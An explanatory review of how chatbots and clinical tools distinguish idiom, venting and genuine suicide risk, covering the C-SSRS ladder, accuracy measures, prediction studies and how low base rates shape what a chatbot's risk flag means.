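# How well language models distinguish idiom, venting and genuine signs of suicide risk

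## What separates idiom, venting and suicidal intent, and how accuracy is scored

Suicide-risk detection in text means judging from a person's writing whether they may be thinking of suicide or self-injury. Researchers have built software that does this for social-media posts, and companies that run chatbots now do it on live conversations because people in distress turn to chatbots for support. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, reports that up to one in eight US adolescents do so. These chatbots run on large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text how to produce a reply. A *flag* is a system's decision that a message shows possible risk. Over-flagging means treating a figure of speech or a bad day as danger, and under-flagging means missing real danger.

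Both errors are easy to make because harmless and dangerous messages often use the same words. For example, a student posts "I can't do this anymore" above a photo of a maths worksheet, with a row of laughing emojis. A nurse types it after her third double shift, complains about her manager for six lines and says she will hand in her notice on Monday. Someone else writes it at night and adds that it would be a relief not to wake up. A man sends it to his brother with thanks for everything and the passwords to his accounts, a week after giving away his guitar.

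How to read the sentence depends on facts outside it: what "this" refers to (homework, a job, being alive), whether the writer still talks about next week, whether they express a wish to be dead anywhere, and what they have done lately. The farewell example is invented but plausible. Hofmann and Wagner (2023), in *Men's Behavior and Communication in the Days Prior to a Suicide*, interviewed 15 women in Germany who had each lost a father, brother, partner or son to suicide. The remarks the women remembered included "I can't do this anymore." Some of the men had also passed on passwords, moved money to relatives or given belongings away.

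### Idiom, venting, ideation and self-injury

*Idiom* here means words about death or self-harm that are not meant literally, as in "this traffic makes me want to die". *Venting* expresses real misery, anger or exhaustion without a wish to die or injure oneself. *VEILED-SH* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of indirect language about distress, uses the labels "benign" and "distress" for the same two categories.

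*Suicidal ideation* means thoughts of ending one's life, and for this there is a standard ladder. It comes from the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS), an interview that a team from three American universities, Columbia among them, designed so that clinicians and researchers would use the same terms. The Research Foundation for Mental Hygiene's *C-SSRS—Screening* (2008) has five steps of ideation:

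1. The person has wished to be dead, or to fall asleep and not wake up.
2. The person has thought of killing themselves, but not of how, and has no intent or plan.
3. The person has thought of at least one method, without a worked-out plan and without intent to act.
4. The person has some intent to act, but no specific plan.
5. The person has worked out a plan, fully or in part, and has some intent to carry it out.

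Step 1 is *passive* ideation and the other four steps are *active*. *Love and Suicide*, a study of suicidal behaviour that used the scale, makes this division explicit. The scale also separates *intent*, which is meaning to act, from a *plan*, which is having settled the details. A person at step 4 has intent without a plan, and a person at step 3 has thought about method but says they would never go through with it.

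The interviewer always asks about the first two steps and goes on to method, intent and plan only if the person reports thoughts of killing themselves. Five further questions cover how often the most severe thoughts occur, how long they last, whether the person can stop them, what keeps the person from acting on them, and the reasons for having them. Two people on the same step can therefore give very different answers, with one reporting a fleeting thought less than once a week and the other reporting thoughts that fill most of the day.

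The interviewer completes a separate part of the form on behaviour, whatever the person answered about thoughts. It covers attempts, attempts that someone else interrupted or that the person broke off, and preparations such as writing a note. An act counts as an attempt if the person had at least some wish to die, and the interviewer may infer that wish from the circumstances even when the person denies it. *Non-suicidal self-injury* (NSSI), deliberate self-injury without a wish to die, has a separate yes-or-no box. NSSI is not a level of suicidal ideation, although Saltz and Leibowicz place it at the start of a single spectrum that runs through ideation to attempt. They do say that NSSI and suicidality are distinct but often occur in the same people, and that earlier self-injury is among the most reliable signs of later risk.

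*Risk grading* turns answers like these into an ordered label. *Piloting a Peer Support Program for Patients Who Screen Positive* graded patients as moderate risk if they answered yes to the question about method or reported suicidal behaviour more than three months earlier. It graded them as high risk if they answered yes to intent, to a plan, or to suicidal behaviour in the past three months. So a patient who had attempted suicide years earlier and had no current suicidal thoughts could get the same grade as one who was thinking about methods that week.

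Idiom, venting and suicidal intent are harder to separate in people than on a form. One of the women whom Hofmann and Wagner interviewed recalled a man who used to say that he would kill himself if he had not achieved certain things by the age of 25. The family had a macabre sense of humour, and she believed him when he laughed it off. Another man said repeatedly that he had suicidal thoughts and that he would kill himself unless he could move out. This was both a complaint about his living situation and a disclosure, and his relative never took it entirely seriously. Men often seemed more relaxed in their last days, and families thought the bad phase was over. Thirteen of the 15 women had noticed some change, and two had thought it might point to suicide.

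These interviews show that a person can joke about suicide and mean it. They can't show how often this happens, because every man in the sample had died and nobody interviewed the families of men who made the same jokes and lived. *Recognising and responding to suicidal crisis within family and social networks* (2011), a qualitative study in the BMJ, reached a similar view of the difficulty families face and concluded that prevention efforts should highlight "the ambiguous nature of warning signs".

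Annotators, who label texts for researchers, face the same problem with less information. The annotation guide for *Detecting potentially harmful and protective suicide-related content on twitter* (2021) includes example posts for which it is unclear whether the writer is suicidal, joking or using suicide as a metaphor for feeling terrible. One is "These people make me go suicidal". Another is about a suicide note in the form of a maths worksheet and ends "I can't do it anymore". The guide lists these posts under stories of suicidal ideation and attempts. That convention is defensible, but it doesn't settle what the writers meant, and a classifier trained on such labels learns it too.

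### Words, present state and later behaviour

"Accurate" can mean three different achievements here, and each needs its own *reference label*, the judgement or outcome against which researchers score a system.

If a system aims to recognise what the words express, the right reference label is the judgement of trained readers, preferably several, who see the same text and any surrounding conversation the system is given. Tan and colleagues label messages by what the text supports, not by the writer's clinical state. Perfect agreement with such labels means that the system classifies messages as the annotators do.

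A message may not contain enough information to show the writer's present state. The reference label therefore has to come from the writer soon after the message, usually through a clinical interview such as the C-SSRS. Saltz and Leibowicz note that people can move toward crisis and back within a single conversation, so an interview a week later may describe a different state. In another version of the scale, the Research Foundation for Mental Hygiene reminds users that the finding of ideation or behaviour "depends on the judgment of the individual administering the scale". People also hide their state or can't name it. Survivors of suicide attempts who took part in *Factors related to suicide's unpredictability* described suppressing warning signs, and many had found it hard to identify or describe their feelings.

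Scoring a prediction of what the writer will later do requires a record of whether they attempted or died by suicide within a stated period after the message. People's words are a weak guide to whether they will. *Suicidal Communication Prior to Suicide in Children and Young Adults* reviewed the medical records of everyone aged 24 or under who died by suicide in Sweden in a single year, and found that 13% had communicated suicidal plans. Some of the others may have told a friend, or a clinician who did not write it down. Past behaviour predicts better, according to Saltz and Leibowicz, but most AI systems have no access to it.

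A flag can be correct about a person's words and state but still count as a false alarm in a study that scores flags against later attempts. This would happen if, for example, a woman wrote to a chatbot that she had a plan for tonight, the system flagged the message, a friend came over, and she never made an attempt.

### The measures, on one table

Suppose a system reads 1,000 messages, and annotators have decided that 100 of them express suicidal ideation. The numbers are invented.

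| | Annotators: ideation | Annotators: no ideation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System flags | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| System does not flag | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

*Sensitivity*, or recall, is the share of true cases that the system flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. *Specificity* is the share of non-cases that it does not flag, here 810 of 900, or 90%. *Positive predictive value* (PPV), or precision, is the share of flags that are correct, here 80 of 170, or 47%. The annotators judged that more than half of the people flagged had not expressed ideation. PPV also depends on the *base rate*, the share of true cases in the population tested (10% here), and falls as the base rate falls.

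Plain accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is 89%, lower than the 90% a program would score if it never flagged anything.

*F1* combines sensitivity and PPV into one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × (PPV × sensitivity) / (PPV + sensitivity) = 0.59

F1 is high only when both precision and recall are high. It does not count the 810 messages that the system correctly left unflagged. When there are several categories, researchers often compute F1 for each and average the results (macro-F1), so that a rare category counts as much as a common one.

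A specificity figure means little unless the reader knows what the non-cases were, because a model can score well overall while wrongly flagging most idiom and venting. Suppose that 150 of the 900 non-cases are idiom or venting, that the other 750 are about recipes and spreadsheets, and that all 90 false flags fall among the 150. Specificity is then 90% overall but only 40% on idiom and venting.

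Many systems give each message a score and flag those that score above a chosen cut-off. The *area under the curve* (AUC) summarises performance across all possible cut-offs. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. A lower cut-off in the example might catch 95 of the 100 cases and wrongly flag 270 other messages. Sensitivity would rise to 95%, specificity would drop to 70% and PPV to 26%, but the AUC would not change. A good AUC means that the scores rank messages well, but how many cases are missed and how many users are wrongly flagged also depend on the cut-off.

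The reference labels need checking too, and for that researchers measure how well human raters agree. Raw agreement flatters them, because two people who mostly answer "no" will often coincide by luck. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the same table compares two annotators instead of a system and its reference, they agree on 890 messages, so observed agreement is 0.89. One labels 17% of messages "ideation" and the other 10%, so chance alone would give agreement of 0.017 on yes and 0.747 on no, or 0.764 in total. Kappa divides the observed agreement beyond chance (0.89 − 0.764 = 0.126) by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance (1 − 0.764 = 0.236), which gives 0.53. An annotator who always said "no" would agree with the second annotator 90% of the time but have a kappa of zero. For graded risk, weighted versions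 of kappa penalise confusing step 1 with step 5 more heavily than confusing neighbouring steps.

The scoring described so far is based on single messages. Saltz and Leibowicz list larger units that a system might judge instead: a whole conversation, several sessions, an account's history, or signals from outside the product. A system that does well on one unit can do badly on another.

### Where a chat product makes the judgement

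The conversational model makes the judgement every time it composes a reply. Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, said in December 2025 that it shapes these replies through a system prompt (standing instructions that precede every conversation) and reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred answers during training. It acknowledged that users' intentions are "often genuinely ambiguous". Because the model doesn't have to flag a message, a researcher has to infer the judgement from the reply, which may include a clarifying question, offer a helpline or continue with the original topic.

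A separate classifier may run alongside the model that writes the replies. On Claude.ai, a small model scans active conversations and can trigger a banner with crisis resources, whatever the reply contains. Anthropic describes its detection classifiers as prompted or specially fine-tuned versions of Claude. A banner does not establish that the user is at risk, because under its published protocol Anthropic also intends the system to respond when someone asks how to help a friend in distress or works on fiction with significant themes of suicide. A banner shown to a novelist working on such a draft is therefore correct under that protocol, and counts as an error only if the classifier is scored on whether the user is suicidal.

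Some products add human review. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets an adult name someone the company may alert. When automated monitoring flags a conversation, ChatGPT tells the user that an alert is possible, and a small team of specially trained people reviews the case, with a target of under an hour. The contact receives a short notice, without any of the chat, only if the reviewers see a serious safety concern. OpenAI admits that a notice may not always reflect exactly what someone is experiencing. Human review can remove false alarms, but it can't catch conversations that the monitoring never flagged. With the numbers in the table, perfect reviewers would dismiss all 90 mistaken flags but never see the 20 messages that the system missed.

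## Follow-up studies of how well suicide can be predicted

For decades, researchers have recorded warning signs in people, mostly hospital and clinic patients, and then checked who attempted or died by suicide. None of the methods they have tried can reliably identify who will die by suicide.

*Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (Franklin, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2017) pooled 365 studies from the previous 50 years. The studies recorded possible risk factors, such as a diagnosis or a past attempt, and then followed people for an average of nearly ten years. Prediction was only slightly better than chance for every outcome and had not improved over the 50 years. In a plain-language summary, Franklin and Ribeiro explain that random guessing would be right about 50% of the time and that no known risk factor does much better than 60%. They attribute this partly to the research itself,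 because nearly all the studies tested one factor at a time and most of the factors came from the same five broad categories.

### Scales and high-risk categories

Clinicians often add several factors together, on a questionnaire or by a formula, and call patients who score above a cut-off "high risk". Large, Kaneson and colleagues (2016), in *Meta-Analysis of Longitudinal Cohort Studies of Suicide Risk Assessment among Psychiatric Patients*, combined 37 studies of this kind. The studies covered 315,309 psychiatric patients and people assessed after a suicide attempt or self-harm, of whom 3,114 died by suicide. Over an average follow-up of just over five years, 5.5% of the high-risk patients died by suicide, compared with 0.9% of the others.

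So the categories separate people to some extent, but sensitivity was 56% and specificity 79%. Nearly half of the suicides happened among patients in the lower-risk group, and about 94 of every 100 high-risk patients did not die by suicide.

The *odds ratio* also varied widely between samples, from 1.02 to 37, with a pooled value of 4.8. This ratio is the odds of suicide in the high-risk group divided by the odds in the rest, so 1 means no difference. Studies published since 2000 did no better than earlier ones. Large and colleagues saw signs that weaker results had gone unpublished, and correcting for this lowered the pooled ratio to 3.2. However, the studies may understate how well suicide can be predicted, because staff may have prevented some suicides by watching and treating high-risk patients more closely.

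In *Predicting suicidal behaviours using clinical instruments*, Carter, Milner and colleagues (2017) reviewed 70 studies of questionnaires, statistical scores and biological tests. The pooled PPV was 5.5% for suicide and 26.3% for self-harm. *Self-harm* in this research usually means self-poisoning or self-injury whatever the person intended, so it includes both suicide attempts and NSSI and is far more common than suicide. In the 16 evaluations with the lowest risk of bias, the PPV for self-harm was only 16.1%. Carter and colleagues point out that about 16% of people treated in hospital for self-harm repeat it within a year anyway, so the high-risk label added almost no information.

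Lowering the cut-off identifies more of the people who later die by suicide, but soon flags nearly everyone. *ReACT* is a four-item rule for patients who come to an emergency department after self-harm. The review *Instruments for the assessment of suicide risk* reports that the rule had a sensitivity of 90% for later suicide and a specificity of 17% among 18,680 patients, so it flagged more than four in five of those who did not die by suicide.

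### Clinicians' own judgement

*Prediction of Suicide Attempts* (Nock, Millner and colleagues, 2022) tested whether experienced clinicians predict suicide attempts better than questionnaires, since clinicians can notice tone of voice and much else that a questionnaire leaves out. The study included 1,818 adults who had come to the emergency department of Massachusetts General Hospital with psychiatric problems. The treating clinician rated, from 0% to 100%, how likely each patient was to attempt suicide within one month and within six months if untreated. The patients answered questions on a tablet for about 25 minutes, and the researchers computed a risk score from each patient's earlier medical records. The researchers later checked the records and asked the patients to find out who had attempted suicide.

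About 13% of the patients attempted suicide within a month and 22% within six months. Predictions from the clinicians' assessments had an AUC of 0.67 at one month and 0.60 at six, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Predictions from the records alone were slightly better, at 0.71 and 0.65, and those from the patients' own answers were best, at 0.76 and 0.77. Adding the clinicians' assessments to the patients' answers made almost no difference. Nock and colleagues suggest that some patients tell a computer things they keep from a clinician, as earlier research on questionnaires had found. About 40% of the patients did not complete the one-month survey, and the researchers' statistical adjustment can't fully make up for the missing answers.

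Kate Bentley, Chris Kennedy, Taylor Burke and colleagues ran a much larger study in the same hospital system. *Using Machine Learning Models to Improve Clinicians' Assessments of Suicide Risk* (Nonacs, 2025) reports that the study covered 89,957 patients assessed by 2,577 clinicians at 12 hospitals. After a structured interview, the clinician rated the patient's risk as minimal, low, moderate or high. The team then trained machine-learning models (programs that find patterns in past cases) on all 87 items clinicians had recorded during the assessment.

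| Where the assessment took place | Attempted suicide within 90 days | AUC of the clinician's rating | AUC of the best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outpatient clinic | 0.12% | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Inpatient ward | 0.79% | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Emergency department | 2.40% | 0.60 | 0.76 |

The models worked from the clinicians' own notes, so the clinicians had collected useful information that their single rating did not fully reflect. The ratings were also weakest in the emergency department, where attempts were most common. This is probably because outpatients range from people doing fairly well to people in crisis, who are easy to tell apart, while almost everyone assessed for suicide risk in an emergency department is already in trouble. *Prospective validation of an electronic health record-based, real-time suicide risk model* reports a similar drop for a model that ran live on hospital records,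 with an AUC of 0.84 across the whole health system but 0.63 among psychiatric inpatients. A chatbot's classifier might likewise easily separate distressed users from people asking about recipes but still be poor at distinguishing levels of suicide risk among distressed users.

Bentley's team counted a suicide attempt only if it led to an emergency visit with the right diagnosis code, and found that 2.4% of emergency patients made one within 90 days. Nock and colleagues also asked the patients, and found that 13% made an attempt within one month in an emergency department of the same hospital system. The patient groups differed, but some of the gap is probably due to attempts that never reached the records. If a model correctly predicts one of these attempts, the prediction is counted as a false alarm.

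*Doctors, suicide and mental illness* is a small case series from a health service for doctors, where staff gave every patient a risk rating and reviewed it when needed. It describes 21 patients who died. The service had considered 16 of them low risk and only three high risk. A low rating was therefore no assurance of safety, though specificity and PPV can't be calculated without the ratings of all the doctors who lived.

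### Machine learning on health records

After their discouraging review, Franklin and Ribeiro hoped that machine learning would do better. They expected that only a complex combination of hundreds of factors could predict suicidal behaviour, and they cited a study they had done with Colin Walsh in which machine-learning models were about 90% accurate. Large and colleagues' review also included an encouraging study, which used machine learning on the records of US soldiers admitted to hospital for psychiatric treatment and had an odds ratio of 22.

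*Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies with 35 million records and 249,000 cases of suicide or hospital-treated self-harm. The algorithms' sensitivity ranged from 45% to 82% and their specificity from 91% to 95%, depending on the outcome and study design.

The results depend heavily on study design. In a *case-control* study, researchers start with people who have already attempted suicide or died, choose a comparison group, and test whether the model can tell the two groups apart. In a *cohort* study, they trace what happened to everyone in a population. Pooled sensitivity for self-harm was 82% in the case-control studies and 46% in the cohort studies. The top of the 45–82% range therefore comes entirely from case-control studies, where the model's task is easier. In the cohort studies, the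 models missed more than half of the people who went on to harm themselves or die.

Case-control studies also inflate PPV, because the researchers decide how many cases the sample contains. One Turkish study in the review used blood counts to distinguish emergency patients who had attempted suicide from healthy people. Its sensitivity was 78%, its specificity 88% and its PPV 84%. Bentley's model had similar sensitivity (70%) and specificity (87%) over 812,114 assessments, but its PPV was 2.2%. Nearly half of the Turkish sample had attempted suicide, while an attempt followed only 0.4% of the assessments in Boston. Franklin and Ribeiro's 90% figure also came from a case-control study, in which 63% of participants had attempted suicide.

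In the cohort studies, positive predictive value (PPV) was 17% for self-harm and 6% for suicide. Even 6% may be too high, since it is based on an assumed suicide rate of 0.7% of the population per year. Four of the American cohort studies, each with more than two million records, predicted suicide within 90 days. PPV was 0.3% in three of them and 13.9% in the fourth. Spittal and colleagues judged only three of the 53 studies to have a low risk of bias.

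Somé, Noormohammadpour and Lange (2024), in *The use of machine learning on administrative and survey data*, reviewed 104 studies and concluded more favourably that machine learning achieves "good prediction". They judged the models by AUC, which averaged 0.81. Well over a third of the studies were cross-sectional, with predictors and outcome measured at the same time, and some models predicted suicidal thoughts rather than behaviour. Spittal and colleagues found similar AUCs, from 0.69 to 0.93, so the two teams disagree mainly about whether ranking people this well is useful.

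Spittal and colleagues also conclude that the models are no better than the older scales, which may be a little harsh. The high-risk categories in Large and colleagues' review flagged 21% of the people who did not die by suicide, while the newer models flag about 5%. Part of this drop comes from a stricter cut-off, since the models also flag fewer of the people who did die by suicide, 45% against 56%. But a flagged patient's chance of dying by suicide is about as low as it was with the older scales.

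### Stated thoughts of suicide as a predictor

A system that reads chat messages usually has only what the person writes, without diagnoses or hospital records, so the closest comparison is with studies of whether people who express suicidal ideation later die by suicide. *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019) pooled 71 of these studies, covering nearly 4.7 million people and 5,811 suicides. As a test for later suicide, expressed ideation had a sensitivity of 41% and a specificity of 86%. Its PPV was 1.7% in the cohort studies, which lasted nine years on average.

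McHugh and colleagues had expected ideation to be a better test outside psychiatric care, where people have fewer other risk factors to confound the results. Its sensitivity there was only 22%, half that among psychiatric patients. The table compares these results with those for risk categories and machine learning. The rows differ in population and length of follow-up, so small differences between them mean little.

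| Predictor | Outcome | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk category (Large and colleagues) | Suicide, about 5 years | 56% | 79% | 5.5% |
| Machine learning, cohort studies (Spittal and colleagues) | Suicide, mostly 30 days to 2 years | 45% | 95% | 6% |
| Machine learning, cohort studies (Spittal and colleagues) | Hospital-treated self-harm, mostly 30 days to 2 years | 46% | 95% | 17% |
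| Expressed ideation, psychiatric patients (McHugh and colleagues) | Suicide, often over years | 46% | 81% | 3.9% |
| Expressed ideation, other populations (McHugh and colleagues) | Suicide, often over years | 22% | 96% | 0.3% |

Suicidal thoughts predict suicide poorly, partly because they are much more common than suicide. Across the 71 studies, about 127,000 people had expressed suicidal thoughts, and 2,082 of them died by suicide.

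Timing is another reason. Most of the researchers recorded ideation once, at the start of a follow-up that often lasted years. Suicidal thoughts can come and go over short periods, so a person who truthfully denies them may have them months later. McHugh and colleagues think many of the people who died without having expressed ideation probably developed it closer to their deaths.

Other people have suicidal thoughts but deny them, or nobody asks. The studies recorded whether a person had *expressed* suicidal ideation, so they can't distinguish someone who hid it from someone who had none. The Swedish review of medical records and the accounts of people who survived attempts both suggest that people often don't disclose suicidal thoughts. A denial is therefore weak evidence of safety, though neither source shows how many of the people who died had falsely denied such thoughts.

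Prediction probably depends on what the person expresses and how the researcher asks. Suicide plans had an odds ratio of 8.5, compared with 3.0 for a wish to die, which matches their order on the C-SSRS ladder. However, only four studies looked at plans and two at a wish to die. A direct written question can also do better than the average. *Instruments for the assessment of suicide risk* includes a study of 84,418 patients with depression or anxiety who answered the suicide item on the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire. The item had a sensitivity of 80% for later suicide, but also flagged 30% of the patients who did not die by suicide. Only 46 patients died, and the reviewers rated the certainty of this evidence as low.

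### Whether a weak prediction is worth acting on

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidelines for England, advises clinicians not to rely on these predictions. Its 2011 guideline on self-harm, which Carter and colleagues quote, says "Do not use risk assessment tools and scales to predict future suicide", and the same applies to predicting repeated self-harm. Spittal and colleagues cite NICE's 2022 guideline among those that advise against sorting patients by risk to decide who gets aftercare. After an episode of self-harm, a mental health professional should instead try to understand with the patient why it happened, assess what the patient needs, and make sure the patient is offered that care.

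Guidance is less consistent in the United States. According to Spittal and colleagues, the US Preventive Services Task Force has not endorsed suicide-risk screening in primary care, while the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, recommends screening everyone over 12 in behavioural health services for suicidal ideation.

Both sides of the dispute can cite the results of *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits*, in which Simon and colleagues (2018) built models from 313 characteristics in patients' records. The 5% of mental health visits with the highest scores accounted for 43% of the suicide attempts and 48% of the suicides in the next 90 days. After one of those visits, 5.4% of patients attempted suicide and 0.26% died by suicide within the same period.

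Spittal and colleagues conclude from this that intensive care would go mostly to the wrong people. About 95 of every 100 flagged patients would not have attempted suicide, and more than half of the attempts would happen among patients the model had not flagged. They add that a focus on risk can falsely reassure staff and distract them from seeing every patient promptly and following up. Some treatments, including cognitive behavioural therapy, reduce repeated self-harm without patients first being sorted by risk.

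Supporters of prediction reply that a 5.4% chance of a suicide attempt within three months is very high, and that it is sensible to start with a small group that accounts for nearly half of the deaths. Nock and colleagues make this case for their own model. The 29% of emergency patients with the highest scores accounted for 65% of the attempts in the following month, and 31% of these high-scoring patients attempted suicide. Nock and colleagues call this "clinically actionable". They also rely on cost simulations, which Spittal and colleagues discuss in more detail. In one, a programme of active contact and follow-up was cost-effective if the test used to select patients had a sensitivity of at least 17% at 95% specificity. For cognitive behavioural therapy, the threshold was 36%. The pooled models in the cohort studies pass both thresholds.

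Spittal and colleagues accept the simulations but object that a programme could be cost-effective and still leave out most of the people it might have helped. This is a good objection if the alternative is to help everyone, as it often is for patients who come to hospital after self-harm. Nock and colleagues largely agree for emergency patients. They see no need for a model to decide who gets safety planning or follow-up contact, because even the lowest-risk patients in their study were at high enough risk to make these cost-effective. They would use a model to decide who gets hospital admission and intensive case management.

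The objection is weaker where a service can't help everyone, or where the help places little burden on anyone. Carter and colleagues, who oppose risk categories, say that the PPV a clinician needs depends on what the clinician will do with the result. Involuntary admission is intrusive and expensive and can damage a person's job prospects and social standing, so it requires a very high PPV. A lower one can justify a brief treatment that is unlikely to harm someone who didn't need it. By that argument, a chatbot has good reason to ask a gentle question or offer a helpline on weak evidence, as long as doing so is harmless, but much less reason to set off an emergency response.

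A trial can directly test whether acting on a flag prevents suicide attempts, which none of these accuracy figures shows. BiotechHunter's *Implementation of Suicide Risk Models in Health Systems* lists such a trial at three American health systems, with 394,000 participants and a planned completion date of August 2025. The trial tests a care pathway based on a model that predicts attempts in the 90 days after an outpatient visit.

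### What a "genuine risk signal" can mean

Someone who calls a message a genuine risk signal might mean that the writer is having suicidal thoughts, is more likely than other people to attempt suicide, or is going to attempt it. The follow-up studies support a modest version of the second claim. In McHugh and colleagues' review, the odds of suicide were about 3.4 times as high among people who had expressed ideation. The studies don't support the third claim, because only about 2 in 100 people who had expressed ideation died by suicide during the follow-up.

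That figure is a nine-year average, so it is very little help in judging someone's risk tonight. Large and colleagues found no studies that looked at suicides over less than a month, and McHugh and colleagues leave open whether ideation measured closer to a suicide would predict it better. If a woman tells a chatbot that she has a plan for this evening, her risk over the next few hours may be far higher than 1.7%, and the average doesn't justify reassuring her friends or ignoring her message.

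"Genuine" therefore most defensibly describes the writer's present state, meaning that the person is thinking about suicide now, perhaps with intent or a plan. This can be true whether or not an attempt follows, and it is reason enough to respond. McHugh and colleagues defend asking patients about suicidal thoughts on the same grounds. They don't think ideation meaningfully predicts suicide, but they say that patients who express it "are making important communications about their inner world". The absence of a signal is much less reliable. Outside psychiatric settings, nearly 80% of the people who later died by suicide had not expressed suicidal thoughts when researchers or clinicians recorded whether they had, so even a perfect reader of their words at that point would have had nothing to flag.

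## How rarity determines what a flag means

If a flag means only that the writer is thinking about suicide now, the chance that it is correct depends on how common such messages are as well as on how good the system is. On a general-purpose chatbot, they are very rare. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent, and that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. At rates this low, even an accurate system can be wrong about most of the messages it flags.

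### Bayes' rule

Call the base rate *p*. Of all the messages a system reads, the share that are true cases and get a flag is sensitivity × *p*. The share that are harmless but get a flag anyway is (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*). PPV is the correct flags divided by all the flags:

PPV = (sensitivity × p) / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

This is Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The hypothetical system in the first section, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, had a PPV of 47% when 10% of messages expressed ideation. If only 0.05% did, its PPV would be 0.4%.

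The table shows how a better system would perform with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99% or 99.9%. These figures are assumptions, because OpenAI's post doesn't report sensitivity or specificity. Counts are per million messages or per million users.

| What the system judges | True cases | Assumed specificity | Correct flags | False flags | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 500 | 99% | 450 | 9,995 | 4% |
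| Messages | 500 | 99.9% | 450 | about 1,000 | 31% |
| Weekly users | 1,500 | 99% | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |
| Weekly users | 1,500 | 99.9% | 1,350 | about 1,000 | 57% |

With specificity at 99%, even perfect sensitivity would raise the PPV per message only from 4.3% to 4.8%. OpenAI writes in a footnote, "To get useful recall, we have to tolerate some false positives." It compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

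Bayes' rule is easier to use with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that a message is a true case before it is flagged, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The *likelihood ratio* is sensitivity / (1 − specificity), or how many times more likely the system is to flag a true case than a harmless message. For a single ChatGPT message, the prior odds are 1 to 1,999. The assumed system has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.01 = 90, so the posterior odds are 90 to 1,999, or about 1 to 22, which is the same 4%. Its flags would be right more often than wrong only if the likelihood ratio exceeded 1,999, which at 90% sensitivity requires a specificity above 99.95%.

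The odds form also shows why equally strong evidence can justify different conclusions in different settings. Spittal and colleagues calculated that a likelihood ratio of 10 gives a PPV of 0.1% for suicide within a year in the general population, but 66% for repeated self-harm among people just treated for it in hospital. PPV can vary between chatbots for the same reason. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), an audit of the mental-health chatbot Ash, measured a PPV of 54.5% at a specificity of about 99%, in a sample where 1% of the conversations were true cases.

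ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in October 2025, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, cited in Health Tech World's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms* (2025). OpenAI's figure of 0.15% would be 1.2 million of those users. With the assumed sensitivity of 90% and specificity of 99%, the system would flag 1.08 million of them and miss 120,000. It would also flag nearly 8 million people who had expressed no planning or intent.

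OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that the number of users had grown to more than 900 million by February 2026. If the share had stayed the same, the 1.2 million would have grown to about 1.35 million. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), published in September, still bases its estimate of more than a million on the October 2025 data.

A specificity of 99% per user is also harder to reach than it looks, because a system that reads one message at a time can make a mistake on each one. If mistakes were independent, a specificity of 99% per message would wrongly flag about 40% of users who send 50 messages in a week at least once. Keeping that share to 1% would require a specificity of about 99.98% per message. Real mistakes probably cluster, since one person writing a dark novel can cause dozens of them, so the true share would be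 lower than 40%.

### Estimating the base rate with an imperfect detector

These sums take OpenAI's percentages as given, but OpenAI needed a detector to estimate them. It warns that because such conversations are so uncommon, small differences in measurement can significantly change the figures it reports. The reason is that a detector's count includes its mistakes:

measured rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

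*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula in estimating what share of views on Pinterest goes to content that breaks the site's rules. If the true rate is 0.1% and the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless items, about half of its detections are false. If it also catches 90% of the items that break the rules, the measured rate is 90% too high.

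Solving the formula for *p* gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

p = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If OpenAI's figure of 0.05% of messages were an uncorrected count from a detector with 90% sensitivity, the true rate would be 0.044% at a specificity of 99.99%, but only 0.011% at 99.96%. Few validation studies could distinguish between those two specificities.

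A detector with the 99% specificity assumed earlier would wrongly flag about 1% of messages, so a raw count of its flags could not have been as low as 0.05%. OpenAI either used a far more specific detector or did more than count flags, but it did not state which in its post. The PPVs of 4% and 12% therefore illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates of how well ChatGPT's own detection performs.

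Missed cases can also make the published figure too low. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an automated judge of commercial AI agents that caught only about a fifth of the problem patterns. If OpenAI's detector were that insensitive and made no false flags, the true rate would be 0.25% of messages, five times the published figure. If a judge flags nothing, no formula can recover the true rate from its output. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when the detector is weak, because it divides by a small number, which magnifies every error in the inputs.

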